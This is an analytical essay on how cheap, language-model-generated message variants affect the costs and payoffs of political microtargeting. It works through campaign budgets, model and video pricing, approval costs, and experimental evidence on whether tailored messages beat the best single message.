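# How cheap message variants change the economics of political microtargeting

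## What does a campaign pay for, and which of these costs have language models cut?

Political microtargeting is the practice of using data about voters to choose which message each one gets. A campaign that knows the age, party registration and voting record of everyone on a street may send one house a leaflet about prescription prices and the house next door a leaflet about property tax. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) uses the word for personalising persuasive messages with personal data, but it covers two decisions that are better kept apart. Targeting is deciding whom to reach, and tailoring is deciding what to say to them, given who they are. A campaign can do either alone. It can send a single message to a chosen list of undecided voters, or text the whole district and change the wording by age group.

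Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mainly affect tailoring, because they write a new version of a message in seconds. Versions that serve the same purpose are called variants, and they need not be tailored to anyone. A campaign may write twenty for the same audience to find out which works best, then send that one to everyone.

How easily anyone can tell whether a campaign message worked depends on its purpose. A fundraising email can be judged by the money that arrives within a day or two. A turnout message urges people who already support the candidate to vote. In the United States, public records later show who voted, though not for whom, so a campaign can compare the people it contacted with similar people it didn't. A persuasion message tries to change whom people vote for, which can't be checked directly because the ballot is secret. The usual substitute is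 to show an ad to a randomly chosen group, keep it from another group (the control group), and compare how the two groups say they will vote.

That difference is the persuasive effect. Researchers give it in percentage points or in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. An effect of 0.5 percentage points means that for every thousand people who see the ad, five more back the candidate than otherwise would have. This is a net figure, since an ad can also turn some people against the candidate.

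### Four costs and one identity

Campaigns spend their message budgets on voter data, making messages, testing them and buying an audience. These costs grow in different ways.

The basic source of campaign data in the United States is the voter file, a list of registered voters with their addresses, ages and a record of the elections they voted in. Commercial firms add consumer records and statistical guesses about each person's views. A campaign usually buys or rents this data once for the season, at a price that depends on the number of voters on the list and doesn't rise when the campaign writes another message. Some advertising platforms also charge for data each time they show an ad, so that part of the cost rises with the number of showings, like the cost of an audience.

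A campaign pays to write, design or film, edit and approve each variant of a message. It also pays to test each one, because every new variant needs its own group of viewers, though all the variants in a test can share one control group. Finally, it pays for reach, which means both the number of voters who see a message and the money spent on showing it to them. This spending grows with the number of viewers, because television stations, social media platforms and texting companies charge per showing or per message sent. Showing ten variants to 10,000 people each therefore costs about as much as showing one variant to 100,000 people.

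What the campaign gets for all this follows from a simple identity:

votes gained = people reached × effect per person

Suppose a candidate for a state legislature pays $5,000 for data and makes two variants of a video. Each variant costs $5,000 to make and $2,500 to test. The campaign pays 50 cents per voter reached, which covers several showings, and reaches 200,000 voters. The total is $5,000 + 2 × $7,500 + $100,000, or $120,000. If the better video has an effect of 0.5 percentage points, the campaign gains 1,000 votes. Its cost per vote, meaning total spending divided by net votes gained, is $120.

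If the cost of making a variant falls from $5,000 to $100, the bill drops to $110,200 and the cost per vote to about $110. This saves 8 percent. Even free videos would save little more, because making them took only a twelfth of the original budget.

Cheap variants are worth more than this only if they raise the effect per person. Suppose half of the 200,000 voters are retired. Video A moves the retired by 0.8 points and the others by 0.2, while video B moves the retired by 0.3 and the others by 0.6. Sent to everybody, A gains 1,000 votes and B gains 900, so A is the best single message. Sending A to the retired and B to the rest gains 800 + 600 = 1,400 votes, so tailoring adds 400.

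The tailored campaign has to be compared with A's 1,000 votes. Comparing it with no campaign, or with an arbitrarily chosen message, makes tailoring look better than it is. If A had been stronger in both groups, tailoring would have added nothing, however many variants the campaign had written. Real groups of voters may differ much less in their responses than the retired and the others do in this example, and much of the dispute over microtargeting is about how large those differences are.

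Testing is now the cost that limits the number of variants. At the old price, fifty videos would have cost $380,000 in data, production and testing before the campaign had bought any audience. At the new price they cost $135,000, of which $125,000 is for testing.

### Many versions before language models

Campaigns were producing variants in bulk long before they had language models. In Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign, an email team of about twenty writers drafted as many as eighteen versions of a fundraising appeal, sent each to a small random slice of the mailing list, and then sent the version that raised the most to everyone else. This is an A/B test, a comparison of two or more variants shown to randomly divided groups. For one email that summer, with the subject line "I will be outspent", the campaign's projections ran from about $400,000 for the weakest version to about $2.5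 million for the strongest. The staff told reporters afterwards that they had been bad at guessing the winners. However, the team was comparing donations, which it could count within hours. These results are not evidence that eighteen versions of a persuasive ad would differ as much, or that a campaign could find the best one as cheaply.

Donald Trump's 2016 campaign took the method to Facebook. Brad Parscale, who ran its digital side, said that it put out 50,000 to 60,000 versions of its ads on an ordinary day. According to an internal Facebook paper that Bloomberg reported on in 2018, Trump's campaign ran 5.9 million versions between June and November, against 66,000 for Hillary Clinton's. Software made these versions by combining a much smaller stock of headlines, pictures and button colours, and Facebook's system showed more of the combinations that drew clicks, sign-ups or donations.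 Variants that differed only in a colour or a phrase were therefore already nearly free in 2016, and language models have since cut the price of variants that make different arguments.

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked for the Trump campaign, made the grandest claims of the period. It advertised thousands of data points on every American adult and said it could fit messages to personality. It had also obtained Facebook data on as many as 87 million people through a researcher's personality quiz, and when the press exposed this in March 2018, many people believed the company's advertising. Britain's Information Commissioner, the national data protection regulator, examined the company's seized servers and reported in 2020 that it had used mostly familiar methods and commonly available software. Its predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside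 the data used to build them, and some of its staff had privately doubted its public claims. The company did breach people's privacy, but the regulators did not measure whether its messages had changed any votes.

### The price of one variant

Model companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, and they charge more for the text a model produces than for the text a customer puts in. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a model meant for bulk work, Google charges $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. OpenAI lists $2 and $10 for GPT-6 Sol, and $10 and $50 for the stronger GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic charges $8 and $40 for Claude Fable 5.2, which is among the strongest models on public sale.

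Suppose a campaign gives the model a 1,000-token brief (the candidate's positions, a description of the voters, an example or two) and the model reasons for 2,000 tokens, which the companies bill as output. A 40-token text message then costs about half a cent with Flash-Lite, a little over 2 cents with GPT-6 Sol and 11 cents with Astra. A 400-token email costs between 0.6 and 13 cents. Rate changes hardly matter at this level. When a promotional price ended on December 1, Gemini 4 Carbon's rates doubled to $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing*, and the cost of the same email rose from under 3 cents to about 5.

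The cost of having people make campaign messages depends on their wages. At $40 an hour, a text message that takes a staff writer 15 minutes costs the campaign $10, an email that takes two hours costs $80, and an image ad that takes a designer three hours costs $120. OpenAI charges $30 per million output tokens for image generation, according to its *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare*, so even an image that used 10,000 tokens would cost 30 cents.

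Video costs have fallen the most. A simulation of ad testing by political scientists assumes that each ad costs $15,000 to produce. In a 2025 article by NOTUS (2025), a Washington news outlet, Julie Sweet of the American Association of Political Consultants described small campaigns as lacking "a $200,000 production budget". In November 2026, Nangia's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026) announced a Google video model that makes 15-second clips at a price 30 percent lower than before. The new price is $0.07 per second at 720p, a modest resolution, according to gen-ai.news' *Google Releases Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026). At that price, two clips make 30 seconds of raw footage for $2.10, or $21 if the campaign throws away nine takes for every one it keeps.

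| One variant | People make it | The model's bill, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text message | $10 (15 minutes at $40 an hour) | 0.5 to 11 cents |
| Email | $80 (2 hours) | 0.6 to 13 cents |
| Image ad | $120 (3 hours) | about 30 cents, at 10,000 tokens |
| 30-second video | $15,000 | $2.10 for one take, $21 for ten |

Campaigns pay well over the last figure in the table for a finished video. In Campaigns & Elections' *The 2026 Midterms Are Where AI Meets the TV Ad* (2026), David Naffis puts entry-level production of a television ad in the hundreds of dollars and says the time needed has fallen from weeks to hours. He writes that a campaign that used to make two or three main spots for a whole election can now make dozens. Naffis runs Adwave, which sells television advertising to small businesses and local campaigns, so he has reason to quote a low price, but even his price is many times the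 cost of the footage. The rest presumably covers editing, sound, the seller's margin and labor. Estimates of the labor vary. One enthusiast in Davis Vanguard's *AI Could Empower Insurgent Candidates in 2026 Elections* (2026) thinks "a couple of hours" is enough for a commercial of network quality, while Greenwood (2026), in *AI Didn't Make Me Faster. It Made Me Better*, describes a creative process built around AI as "labor intensive – achingly so". Both could be right if the first means an acceptable ad and the second a very good one.

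Firms that make campaign ads have adopted AI tools. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* (2025) reports that Push Digital Group, a Republican firm, uses AI to automatically make hundreds of ad variants for its clients. It also cites a survey by the consultants' association in which most members' firms already used AI regularly.

How much this saves a campaign depends on its size. Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, reported a count by the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising. By mid-October 2026 the group had found 220 political ads made at least partly with AI and at least $137 million of spending on them, or over $620,000 per ad. A few heavily aired ads probably pull that average up, but a production cost of $15,000 is under 3 percent of it, so removing that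 cost altogether changes little. For a state assembly candidate with a total budget of $200,000, two conventional spots at $15,000 each would take 15 percent, and Naffis says such candidates mostly stayed off television for this reason.

Campaigns can now also buy television advertising in small amounts through connected TV, meaning ads that arrive by internet streaming and can be aimed at individual households. This lowers the smallest sum worth spending, but neither connected TV nor language models lower the price of reaching each viewer, which broadcasters and platforms set. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) reports an estimate by the tracking firm AdImpact that more than $10 billion had been spent on advertising in the 2026 campaign by late October.

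Voter data and testing have become only slightly cheaper so far. David Kanevsky, a Republican pollster, told NOTUS that he expected the gains to come in drafting questionnaires, writing code and analysing data. That saves analysts some time, but a campaign that tests messages on people still has to pay those people.

### What a model does not make cheaper

Musser (2023), *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, is one of the earlier attempts to price machine-written persuasion, and it explains why a variant still costs more than the fee for running the model. The paper is about state propaganda and was written soon after the release of GPT-4. It takes wages and workloads from press reports on Russian troll farms, where people earned between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour and wrote between 5 and 25 posts an hour. Averaged over those ranges, a human-written post cost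 44 cents. Generating the text of the same post with a model cost between 0.06 and 2.4 cents.

Had the propagandists posted whatever the model wrote, the comparison would have ended there. Musser thought that most would want a person to read each draft first and throw some away. The cost of a post that goes out is then

(human writing cost ÷ speed-up + model cost) ÷ share of drafts that are usable

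where the speed-up is how many times faster a person reviews a draft than writes a post. Suppose reviewing is five times faster, the model costs 1 cent per draft and three drafts in four are usable. The post costs (44 ÷ 5 + 1) ÷ 0.75, or about 13 cents, a saving of 70 percent. Nearly 12 of those 13 cents are the reviewer's time. If the model were free, the post would still cost 12 cents.

Because the model itself costs so little, it saves money roughly when the speed-up from reviewing drafts instead of writing posts exceeds the number of drafts needed for one usable post. If one draft in four is usable, reviewing has to be more than four times as fast as writing. Musser had no good measurement of the speed-up, so he drew values between 2 and 10 at random, ten thousand times. On average, the model began to save money once about a quarter of its drafts were usable, and for a highly reliable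 model the saving reached about 70 percent.

The prices in that calculation are out of date. GPT-4 then cost $60 per million output tokens, six times what the far better GPT-6 Sol costs now, and a campaign today will surely discard fewer drafts. The structure of the calculation has held up better. Wages appear on both sides of the comparison, so the model saves money under about the same conditions whether a writer earns $40 an hour or $4, although the amount saved differs.

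Unlike a propagandist, a campaign has a lawyer and a candidate who must approve its messages, and a model's draft takes them as long to check as a person's. Suppose that approving the text message that cost $10 to write costs another $20. Written by hand, the message costs $30 in total. With the model, on the same assumptions as before, the writing costs $2.67 and the total is $22.67, a saving of about a quarter. For an email that costs $80 to write by hand and the same $20 to approve, the saving is nearly three fifths. When approval costs the same, a model saves a smaller share of the total on messages that are cheaper to write by hand.

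Somebody has to check the facts. Timm and colleagues found it easy to get a small model, GPT-4o-mini, to produce realistic-looking statistics with false sources. An honest campaign would not ask for fabrications, as they did, but models also make things up unprompted, and the candidate is responsible for an error even if it appears in only one of two hundred variants. Somebody also has to check for legal problems, such as a false claim about an opponent, a missing line about who paid, or the wrong disclosure label in a state that requires one. Federal candidates must also say in their own television and radio ads that they approve the message, so each of those ads takes some of the candidate's time.

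Video takes the most checking. The main worry in Campaigns & Elections' *Election Briefing* (2026), an account of a discussion among media strategists that August, is the use of AI to generate a candidate's likeness. Dale Leal describes a video from Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas that showed his opponent, James Talarico, appearing to rewrite the Book of Genesis at a desk. The lines came from things Talarico had said, but the scene was invented, and a notice about the AI content appeared at the 20-second mark. Before such an ad runs, a person has to confirm the remarks, decide whether the setting distorts them and check that the notice is there. A campaign that makes ten versions with different remarks has to repeat these checks for each one.

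AI helps with part of the approval work. Some firms now use synthetic voices in rough cuts that they show clients before an ad airs, according to Campaigns & Elections' *'A Parody Tool'*. The client still has to watch the rough cut, but can reject an idea before anyone has paid a voice actor.

A campaign can avoid some of the cost of sign-off by approving parts instead of whole messages. For example, a lawyer clears thirty factual claims, the candidate agrees to twenty sentences, and the software may only select and rearrange them. The campaign then pays for sign-off once, as it does for voter data, and can again produce thousands of variants. But those variants are much like the Facebook ads of 2016, with the same few arguments in a different order. A new argument might persuade voters whom the old ones did not, but a person still has to read any variant that contains one before it goes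 out.

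## How much does tailoring add when people write the messages?

Many studies of tailoring compare tailored messages with no message, a randomly chosen one, or one meant for somebody else, rather than with the best single message. All of these comparisons overstate how much tailoring adds.

In the earlier example with two videos, the gain from tailoring depends on what the tailored campaign is compared with. Showing video A to retired people and video B to everyone else has an average effect of 0.7 percentage points. That is almost three times the 0.25 points from giving each group the other's video, 47 percent more than the 0.475 points from assigning the videos by coin toss, and 40 percent more than the 0.5 points from showing everyone video A.

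In a survey experiment just before the 2020 US election, Harukawa (2021) showed respondents one of five ads at random, and a statistical model learned from their answers which ad would most change each person's view of Joe Biden. The matched ads beat a randomly chosen one by 8.7 points on a measure of dislike for Biden. That is a large effect, but Harukawa had picked the five ads so that no single one was likely to work best for everyone, and the study doesn't show how the matched ads would have done against the strongest of the five.

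### When a second message is worth sending

Tailoring beats the best single message only if groups of voters rank the messages differently. The table adds a second pair of videos.

| Effect in percentage points | Retired (half) | Others (half) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair: video A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| First pair: video B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Second pair: video C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
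| Second pair: video D | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Video C moves the retired twice as much as it moves the others, but it works better than video D in both groups. A campaign that has both videos therefore gains nothing by tailoring and should send C to everyone. The difference between the groups does matter for targeting, since a campaign that can afford to reach only half of these voters should start with the retired.

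The gain from tailoring comes from groups that respond better to another message than to the best single one. Each group adds its share of the voters multiplied by the margin between the two messages. For A and B that is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.2 points, the 400 extra votes in the earlier example. If the group that preferred B were only a tenth of the voters and preferred it by 0.1 points, the gain would be 0.01 points, or one vote for every 10,000 people reached.

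More generally, one can split the effect of a message on a group into four parts:

effect = overall average + quality of the message + responsiveness of the group + fit between the two

A campaign benefits from message quality by testing its messages and sending out the best one, and from differences in responsiveness by choosing whom to reach. Tailoring adds to these gains only when the fit between message and audience is strong enough that a different message works best for some groups.

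### An immigration bill and basic income

*Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) directly compared tailored messages with the best single message. It covered the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021, a bill backed by President Biden that would have opened a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, and universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. The messages argued for the bill and against basic income, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

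The work had two stages, according to MIT News' *Study*. In the first, more than 23,000 people recruited online either read basic information about a policy or watched one of many video ads about it. A machine-learning model then estimated which ad worked best on people with particular traits. In the second stage, researchers randomly split over 5,000 people into four groups. The control group again got only the basic information. Another group saw the ad that had done best overall in the first stage, and another saw a random ad. In the last group, each person saw the ad the model predicted would work best on them, based on one to four traits such as party, ideology, age or moral values.

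The second stage matters because a researcher who tries many ads on many small groups will find some ad that seems unusually strong in some group by chance alone. Measuring the gain on the same people would count that luck as persuasion. Measuring it on new respondents avoids this because the luck doesn't repeat.

Averaged over the two policies, the tailored ads were about 70 percent more persuasive than the best single ad. Press accounts usually give this figure, but the results for the two policies were quite different. The tailored ads were more than twice as persuasive as the best single ad on the immigration bill, but had no clear advantage on basic income. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a campaign can count on a 70 percent gain.

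The size of the gain is also uncertain. If 5,000 people are split evenly into four groups, the difference between two groups of 1,250 has a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.08 standard deviations, although adjusting for people's prior beliefs would narrow it. If the best single ad moved opinion by 0.1 standard deviations, a 70 percent advantage would add 0.07, which is within that margin. An experiment of this size can detect a doubling more easily than it can distinguish a 30 percent gain from no gain.

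Tailoring on several traits did no better than tailoring on one. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News, "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works," referring to tailoring on several traits. One possible reason is that the other traits do little to predict which argument suits a person. Another is that the first stage, though large, was too small to detect finer differences. Suppose 11,000 people test ten videos and a control on one policy, so that 1,000 people see each video. Splitting them into three party groups leaves about 330 viewers per video in each group, but splitting them by party, sex and four age bands leaves about 42. The average answer of 42 people is typically off by about 0.15 standard deviations, which is more than most political ads move opinion, so the model's choices would mostly reflect noise.

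This is good news for campaigns with limited data, because the voter file lists age and, in many states, party registration. *Who Do Parties Target?*, a 2026 chapter on 2.5 million Facebook and Instagram ads from elections in 95 countries, reports that most campaigns targeted their ads by simple criteria such as location and demographics.

The study does not support guessing which argument will suit which group. A popular theory called moral reframing recommends wording an argument in terms of a group's moral values. Luke Hewitt, who co-wrote the study, had earlier concluded from a large set of survey experiments that the group differences such theories predict are unreliable at best, with mixed results from one issue to the next (*What's at stake in political messaging?*, 2022). So a campaign that writes one leaflet for conservatives and another for liberals, without testing both on each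 group, may well send each group the weaker one.

In a second study, Tappin and colleagues instead tailored which issues each person saw. A model chose from professionally made videos on several issues, all of which pushed viewers to the left. This time they found no evidence that tailoring did better than showing everybody a good, pretested ad on the same issue. Tailoring did clearly beat sending out untested ads, but that gain came as much from testing as from tailoring.

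Many candidates' leaflets share features with both studies. A campaign that writes to one house about prescription prices and to the next about property tax is choosing issues, as in the second study, but all its leaflets serve one goal, as in the first. Neither study measured votes, and opinions about a little-known bill are probably easier to change than a voter's choice between two candidates.

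### Fifty-nine tests of presidential ads

For candidates, the best evidence comes from *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020). In each of 29 weeks between March and November 2016, the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 or 2,000 Americans to watch either real campaign ads, typically one or two, or a car insurance ad. Participants then rated the candidates on a five-point scale and said how they would vote. In total, there were 59 experiments on 49 ads, with 34,000 people.

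On average, an ad moved viewers' ratings of the candidate it was about by 0.05 points in the intended direction. It moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7, so the data are compatible with no effect on votes. Different kinds of viewers responded about equally. Democrats moved 0.035 points more than Republicans on the rating scale and independents 0.023 points more, and neither difference was larger than its standard error. Independents, whom campaigns usually consider persuadable, were no easier to persuade than partisans. People in battleground states, who see many more political ads, responded about as much as people elsewhere.

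Coppock and colleagues concluded that campaigns should think carefully before spending heavily on targeting or tailoring. Their case is stronger against targeting than against tailoring. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly on average, so no group is much more responsive than another. Matching ads to groups could still help, because the averages would also be equal if one ad worked on Democrats and another on Republicans.

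Evidence that particular ads suit particular groups has to come from how much the effects vary when each ad is examined separately within each group. For vote intention, the estimated standard deviation of the true effects was 2 percentage points across whole experiments and stayed at 2 when viewers were divided by party and by battleground state, so the division revealed no extra variation. For candidate ratings, it rose from 0.07 to 0.15 points on a five-point scale, and a statistical test clearly rejected the hypothesis that every group responded equally to every ad. Some of these differences are therefore real, but they are small.

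The only pattern that stood out was that Democrats responded better to ads for their own side. Those ads moved their ratings by 0.106 points and their vote intention by 2.7 percentage points in the intended direction, while ads for the Republican side moved them slightly the wrong way on both measures. Republicans showed no such pattern. Hillary Clinton's campaign could not use this finding to choose which of its own ads to send Democrats, since it had no pro-Trump ads to withhold, and at most the finding suggested reaching Democrats first.

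The experiments were also poorly suited to detecting whether particular ads worked better on particular voters. In a typical week about 250 people saw a given ad, perhaps 80 from each party group, which is too few to detect a half-point difference in vote intention. The researchers did not measure personality, moral values or interest in politics. The ads were mostly high-profile spots, presumably made for a broad audience, so they were a poor test of arguments that appeal only to some people.

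The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Coppock and colleagues tested general-purpose ads for two very famous candidates and found little fit between particular ads and particular groups. Tappin and colleagues found a strong fit between messages and groups for one unfamiliar bill, but not much for basic income. Druckman (2023), in *Persuasive Political Targeting*, says there is surprisingly little research on whether targeted persuasion works. Only a small part of that research consists of experiments comparing tailored messages with the best single message, and all of those experiments used a fixed stock of messages. A language model could write a new message for each group, but *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found that GPT-4's tailored messages did no better than its best general one.

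Tailoring is worthwhile only if it gains more votes than the campaign could get by spending the extra testing money on more viewers. Suppose the state legislative candidate from the earlier example wants to test both videos separately among retired people and everyone else. Measuring each group as precisely as the campaign had measured everyone together takes about twice as many respondents, which costs another $5,000. The same money would buy 10,000 more viewers at 50 cents each, or 50 votes at an effect of 0.5 points, so tailoring has to add more than 50 votes. If the campaign reaches 200,000 voters and the best single video gains 1,000 votes, tailoring has to add more than 5 percent, and even a weak version of the immigration result would be enough. If it reaches 20,000 voters and gains 100 votes, tailoring has to add more than 50 percent, which the immigration ads would have done but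 the basic income ads probably would not.

### Ads matched to personality

Cambridge Analytica's claim was about personality, and three field experiments on more than 3.5 million Facebook users seemed to support it. Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and two colleagues published them in 2017. Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers aimed ads at users who had liked pages that tend to appeal to extraverts, introverts or people who are open to new experiences. In the largest experiment, they advertised cosmetics with lively, sociable ads for extraverts and quiet ones for introverts. Across the experiments, ads matched to personality drew up to 40 percent more clicks and up to 50 percent more purchases than mismatched or ordinary ones.

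The cosmetics experiment compared matched ads with mismatched ones, the same comparison that made videos A and B together look almost three times better than they were. Purchases were also rare, at about 390 among some 3.1 million people reached, or one in 8,000, so a 50% increase is a small change in absolute terms.

In a 2018 letter to the same journal, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised the more basic objection that nobody had assigned the ads to users at random. An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience and a goal, and the company's software then decides, separately for each ad, which members of that audience see it, favouring those it expects to respond. The extraverts who saw the lively ad may therefore have differed from those who saw the quiet one, and may have been more likely to buy cosmetics whichever ad they saw. *Independently testing prosocial interventions*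 (2025), a set of recommendations by 31 researchers, gives the same warning about experiments run through advertising platforms.

Matz and her co-authors replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. They have a point, because software that found better customers for one ad would improve that ad's results with both audiences. To imitate an effect of matching, it would have to find better customers for the lively ad among extraverts and for the quiet ad among introverts. But software that optimises every combination of ad and audience separately might do that, and only Facebook could have checked. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* calls the experiment an "impressive hint" because it involved millions of people. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise, but it doesn't correct for differences between the people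 who saw each ad.

Survey experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who sees what. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, showed people real political ads that either matched or did not match how open they were to new experiences. In three studies, people rated the matched ads as more persuasive, even after a warning that the ads had been aimed at them. Matching ads to personality therefore probably has some effect. However, rating an ad as persuasive doesn't necessarily mean changing your mind, and the comparison was again with mismatched ads. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, pointed out that in a similar paper's results, the ads differed from one another much more than the personalised versions differed from the rest. If a campaign can afford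 only one improvement, this favours finding a better ad over fitting ads to personalities.

### When the message reaches the wrong voter

The example so far assumes that every voter gets the message meant for them. Real lists contain errors, which reduce the gain from tailoring. If the campaign with videos A and B has the wrong label for a fifth of its voters, its average effect falls from 0.7 to 0.61 points, and its advantage over sending A to everyone falls from 0.2 to 0.11 points.

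A misdirected message can reduce support for a candidate, whereas that calculation assumes it is only less persuasive. In survey experiments published in 2013, the political scientists Eitan Hersh and Brian Schaffner compared appeals in which a candidate promised to look after a particular group with more general appeals. Members of the group rarely preferred the targeted appeal. People outside the group rated the candidate lower, by enough to cancel whatever targeting had gained.

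Suppose an appeal to union members does 0.2 points better than a general message when it reaches a union member and 0.6 points worse when it reaches anyone else. If a share *e* of the people on the list are not union members, the average net gain is 0.2 × (1 − *e*) − 0.6 × *e*, which falls to zero when *e* is a quarter. If the loss were also 0.2 points, the net gain would fall to zero when *e* is a half.

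The risk therefore depends on the trait. Campaigns seldom get a voter's age wrong, because they take it from the registration record, but they often have to estimate union membership, religion and opinions on issues statistically. The penalty Hersh and Schaffner found also applies to appeals that name a group. A leaflet about prescription prices that never mentions retired people gives a younger reader less to resent. A campaign with unreliable data can tailor the subject this way and still send a message that makes sense to anyone who opens it.

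## Does tailoring by language models add more?

Most experiments that measure changed opinions have found that tailoring with a language model gains no more than choosing from a fixed stock of ads, even though the model can write messages to order. This is largely because the same model also writes strong untailored messages.

### GPT-4 with and without the reader's details

The largest of these experiments on single written messages dates from July 2023. For *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts recruited 8,587 Americans through Prolific, a paid survey site. Participants reported seven demographic traits, such as age, religion and occupation, and three political ones (party, ideology and political engagement). A control group read nothing. Another group read an argument of about 200 words that GPT-4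 had written without any information about them. Most participants, 64 percent, read an argument that GPT-4 had tailored to between one and nine of their traits, with instructions to use the traits in choosing its arguments and tone but never to mention them. The remaining participants read arguments tailored to traits they did not have.

Each message took one side on sanctions against China, support for NATO, renewable energy or digital privacy (where GPT-4 argued against stronger rights). Participants then answered five questions about the issue. The table gives the difference from the control group.

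| Effect in percentage points | No tailoring | Correct tailoring | Wrong tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| China sanctions | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

On China and NATO, correctly tailored messages did worse than untailored ones by more than chance would easily explain. They did slightly better on privacy and slightly worse on renewable energy, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance. Hardly anyone changed their view on renewable energy, probably because most participants already agreed.

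The average gap of 1.4 points against tailoring could also be due to chance. Based on the published statistics, the true difference is probably between 3.6 points worse and 0.9 points better with tailoring. A 0.9-point advantage would increase the untailored effect by about 14 percent, far less than the doubling that Tappin and colleagues found for the immigration bill. It would still be worthwhile for a campaign that reaches 200,000 voters and needs only a 5 percent increase to cover the cost of its extra testing.

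Each additional trait in GPT-4's instructions added 0.13 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and no single trait worked better than the others. People aged 46 or older responded more to tailored messages than younger people did, but this was the only one of several such comparisons to show a difference, and older readers may simply respond more to messages in general.

Hackenburg and Margetts call the untailored text the "best message", but it was just what GPT-4 wrote when asked for a persuasive argument, and nobody had tested it against alternatives. A message chosen by testing would presumably have been more persuasive. Tailored messages were therefore compared with a weaker message than a campaign that tests its messages would use, and they still did not outperform it.

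The last column of the table rules out the explanation that GPT-4 ignored the traits. On NATO, messages written for the wrong person lost nearly all their effect, so GPT-4 evidently changed something that mattered. But a message for one kind of reader may have to drop arguments that work on almost everybody.

The researchers suggest three reasons for the result. The best argument for a position may depend little on who reads it. GPT-4 may misrepresent what a particular group believes. Or its description of the group may be right on average but too simple, so that a Democrat who differs from the typical Democrat gets a message that reads like a stereotype. Better models could correct a wrong or crude description of a group, but they wouldn't change the result if readers' traits don't matter much.

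Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a similar result with GPT-4 in May 2024. They ran one experiment on immigration (1,862 people) and another on teachers' political views in the classroom (1,819). In each, about 310 people read a general message and about 310 read one that GPT-4 had tailored to their age, religion, income, party and other details. Participants answered the same three questions before and after, and all except those who began neutral read an argument against their own position. Both kinds of message moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither was clearly better. The same was true when participants said whether they would vote for a candidate who took the position in the message.

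These experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 to 2 points or more, around half the whole effect. If tailoring had made the messages a fifth more persuasive, the researchers would probably have missed it.

They did, however, examine what GPT-4 had changed. They had GPT-4o summarize each text's main argument in one sentence, then compared the tailored and general messages using both the full texts and the summaries. The full texts formed separate clusters, so the wording differed, but the summaries overlapped almost completely. Given a reader's whole profile, GPT-4 had mostly made the same argument in a different style. If groups of voters differ in which arguments persuade them, this kind of tailoring can't take advantage of those differences.

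### Ads that seem more persuasive

The evidence in favour of tailoring comes mainly from psychologists and mostly concerns personality. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, studied one trait, openness to new experiences, using ten real political ads from Facebook in Britain. A language model estimated from each ad's text how open the people it appealed to would be. In two studies, 440 and 804 people rated how persuasive the ads were from 1 to 5 and filled in a personality questionnaire. For each standard deviation of mismatch in openness between reader and ad, the rating fell by 0.07 or 0.08 points.

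The researchers then asked GPT-3 and ChatGPT to rewrite ads in two versions, for people high and low in openness, and kept the ten pairs from each model that differed most. About 800 people rated each set. The same mismatch lowered ratings by 0.01 points for GPT-3's ads, which could be chance, and by 0.03 points for ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's two versions differed much more on the openness measure than GPT-3's did, so the newer model was better at following the instruction. But neither model's ads produced as large a matching effect as the existing ads did. The paper describes its effects as small, although it also extrapolates them to thousands of voters in every 100,000.

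Carrella and colleagues, some of whom belong to the same group, are often cited on AI and microtargeting, but they used a language model only to sort existing Facebook ads by openness, not to write them. They showed the ads to people who scored in the top or bottom 30 percent on that trait, for whom a match should matter most. In three studies with 666, 432 and 669 people, matched ads scored 2.68, 2.74 and 2.84 out of 5, and mismatched ads scored 2.47, 2.59 and 2.65. When a pop-up warned that the ad seemed designed to appeal to the reader, the matched ads scored 2.66, 2.71 and 2.76. The warnings removed between a tenth and two fifths of the advantage, and only the largest reduction was distinguishable from chance.

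Neither group included a general ad for comparison, but psychologists did in another series of experiments. They had ChatGPT write ads tailored to each of 297 people, whose personalities they had measured months before, and general ads for the same products. People who saw a personalised ad for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who saw a general one. For Nike sneakers the difference was $5, which could be due to chance. The Rome result is probably the best evidence that a model's tailored message can beat the same model's general one, but the ad was for a holiday, not a political cause, and the payments were hypothetical.

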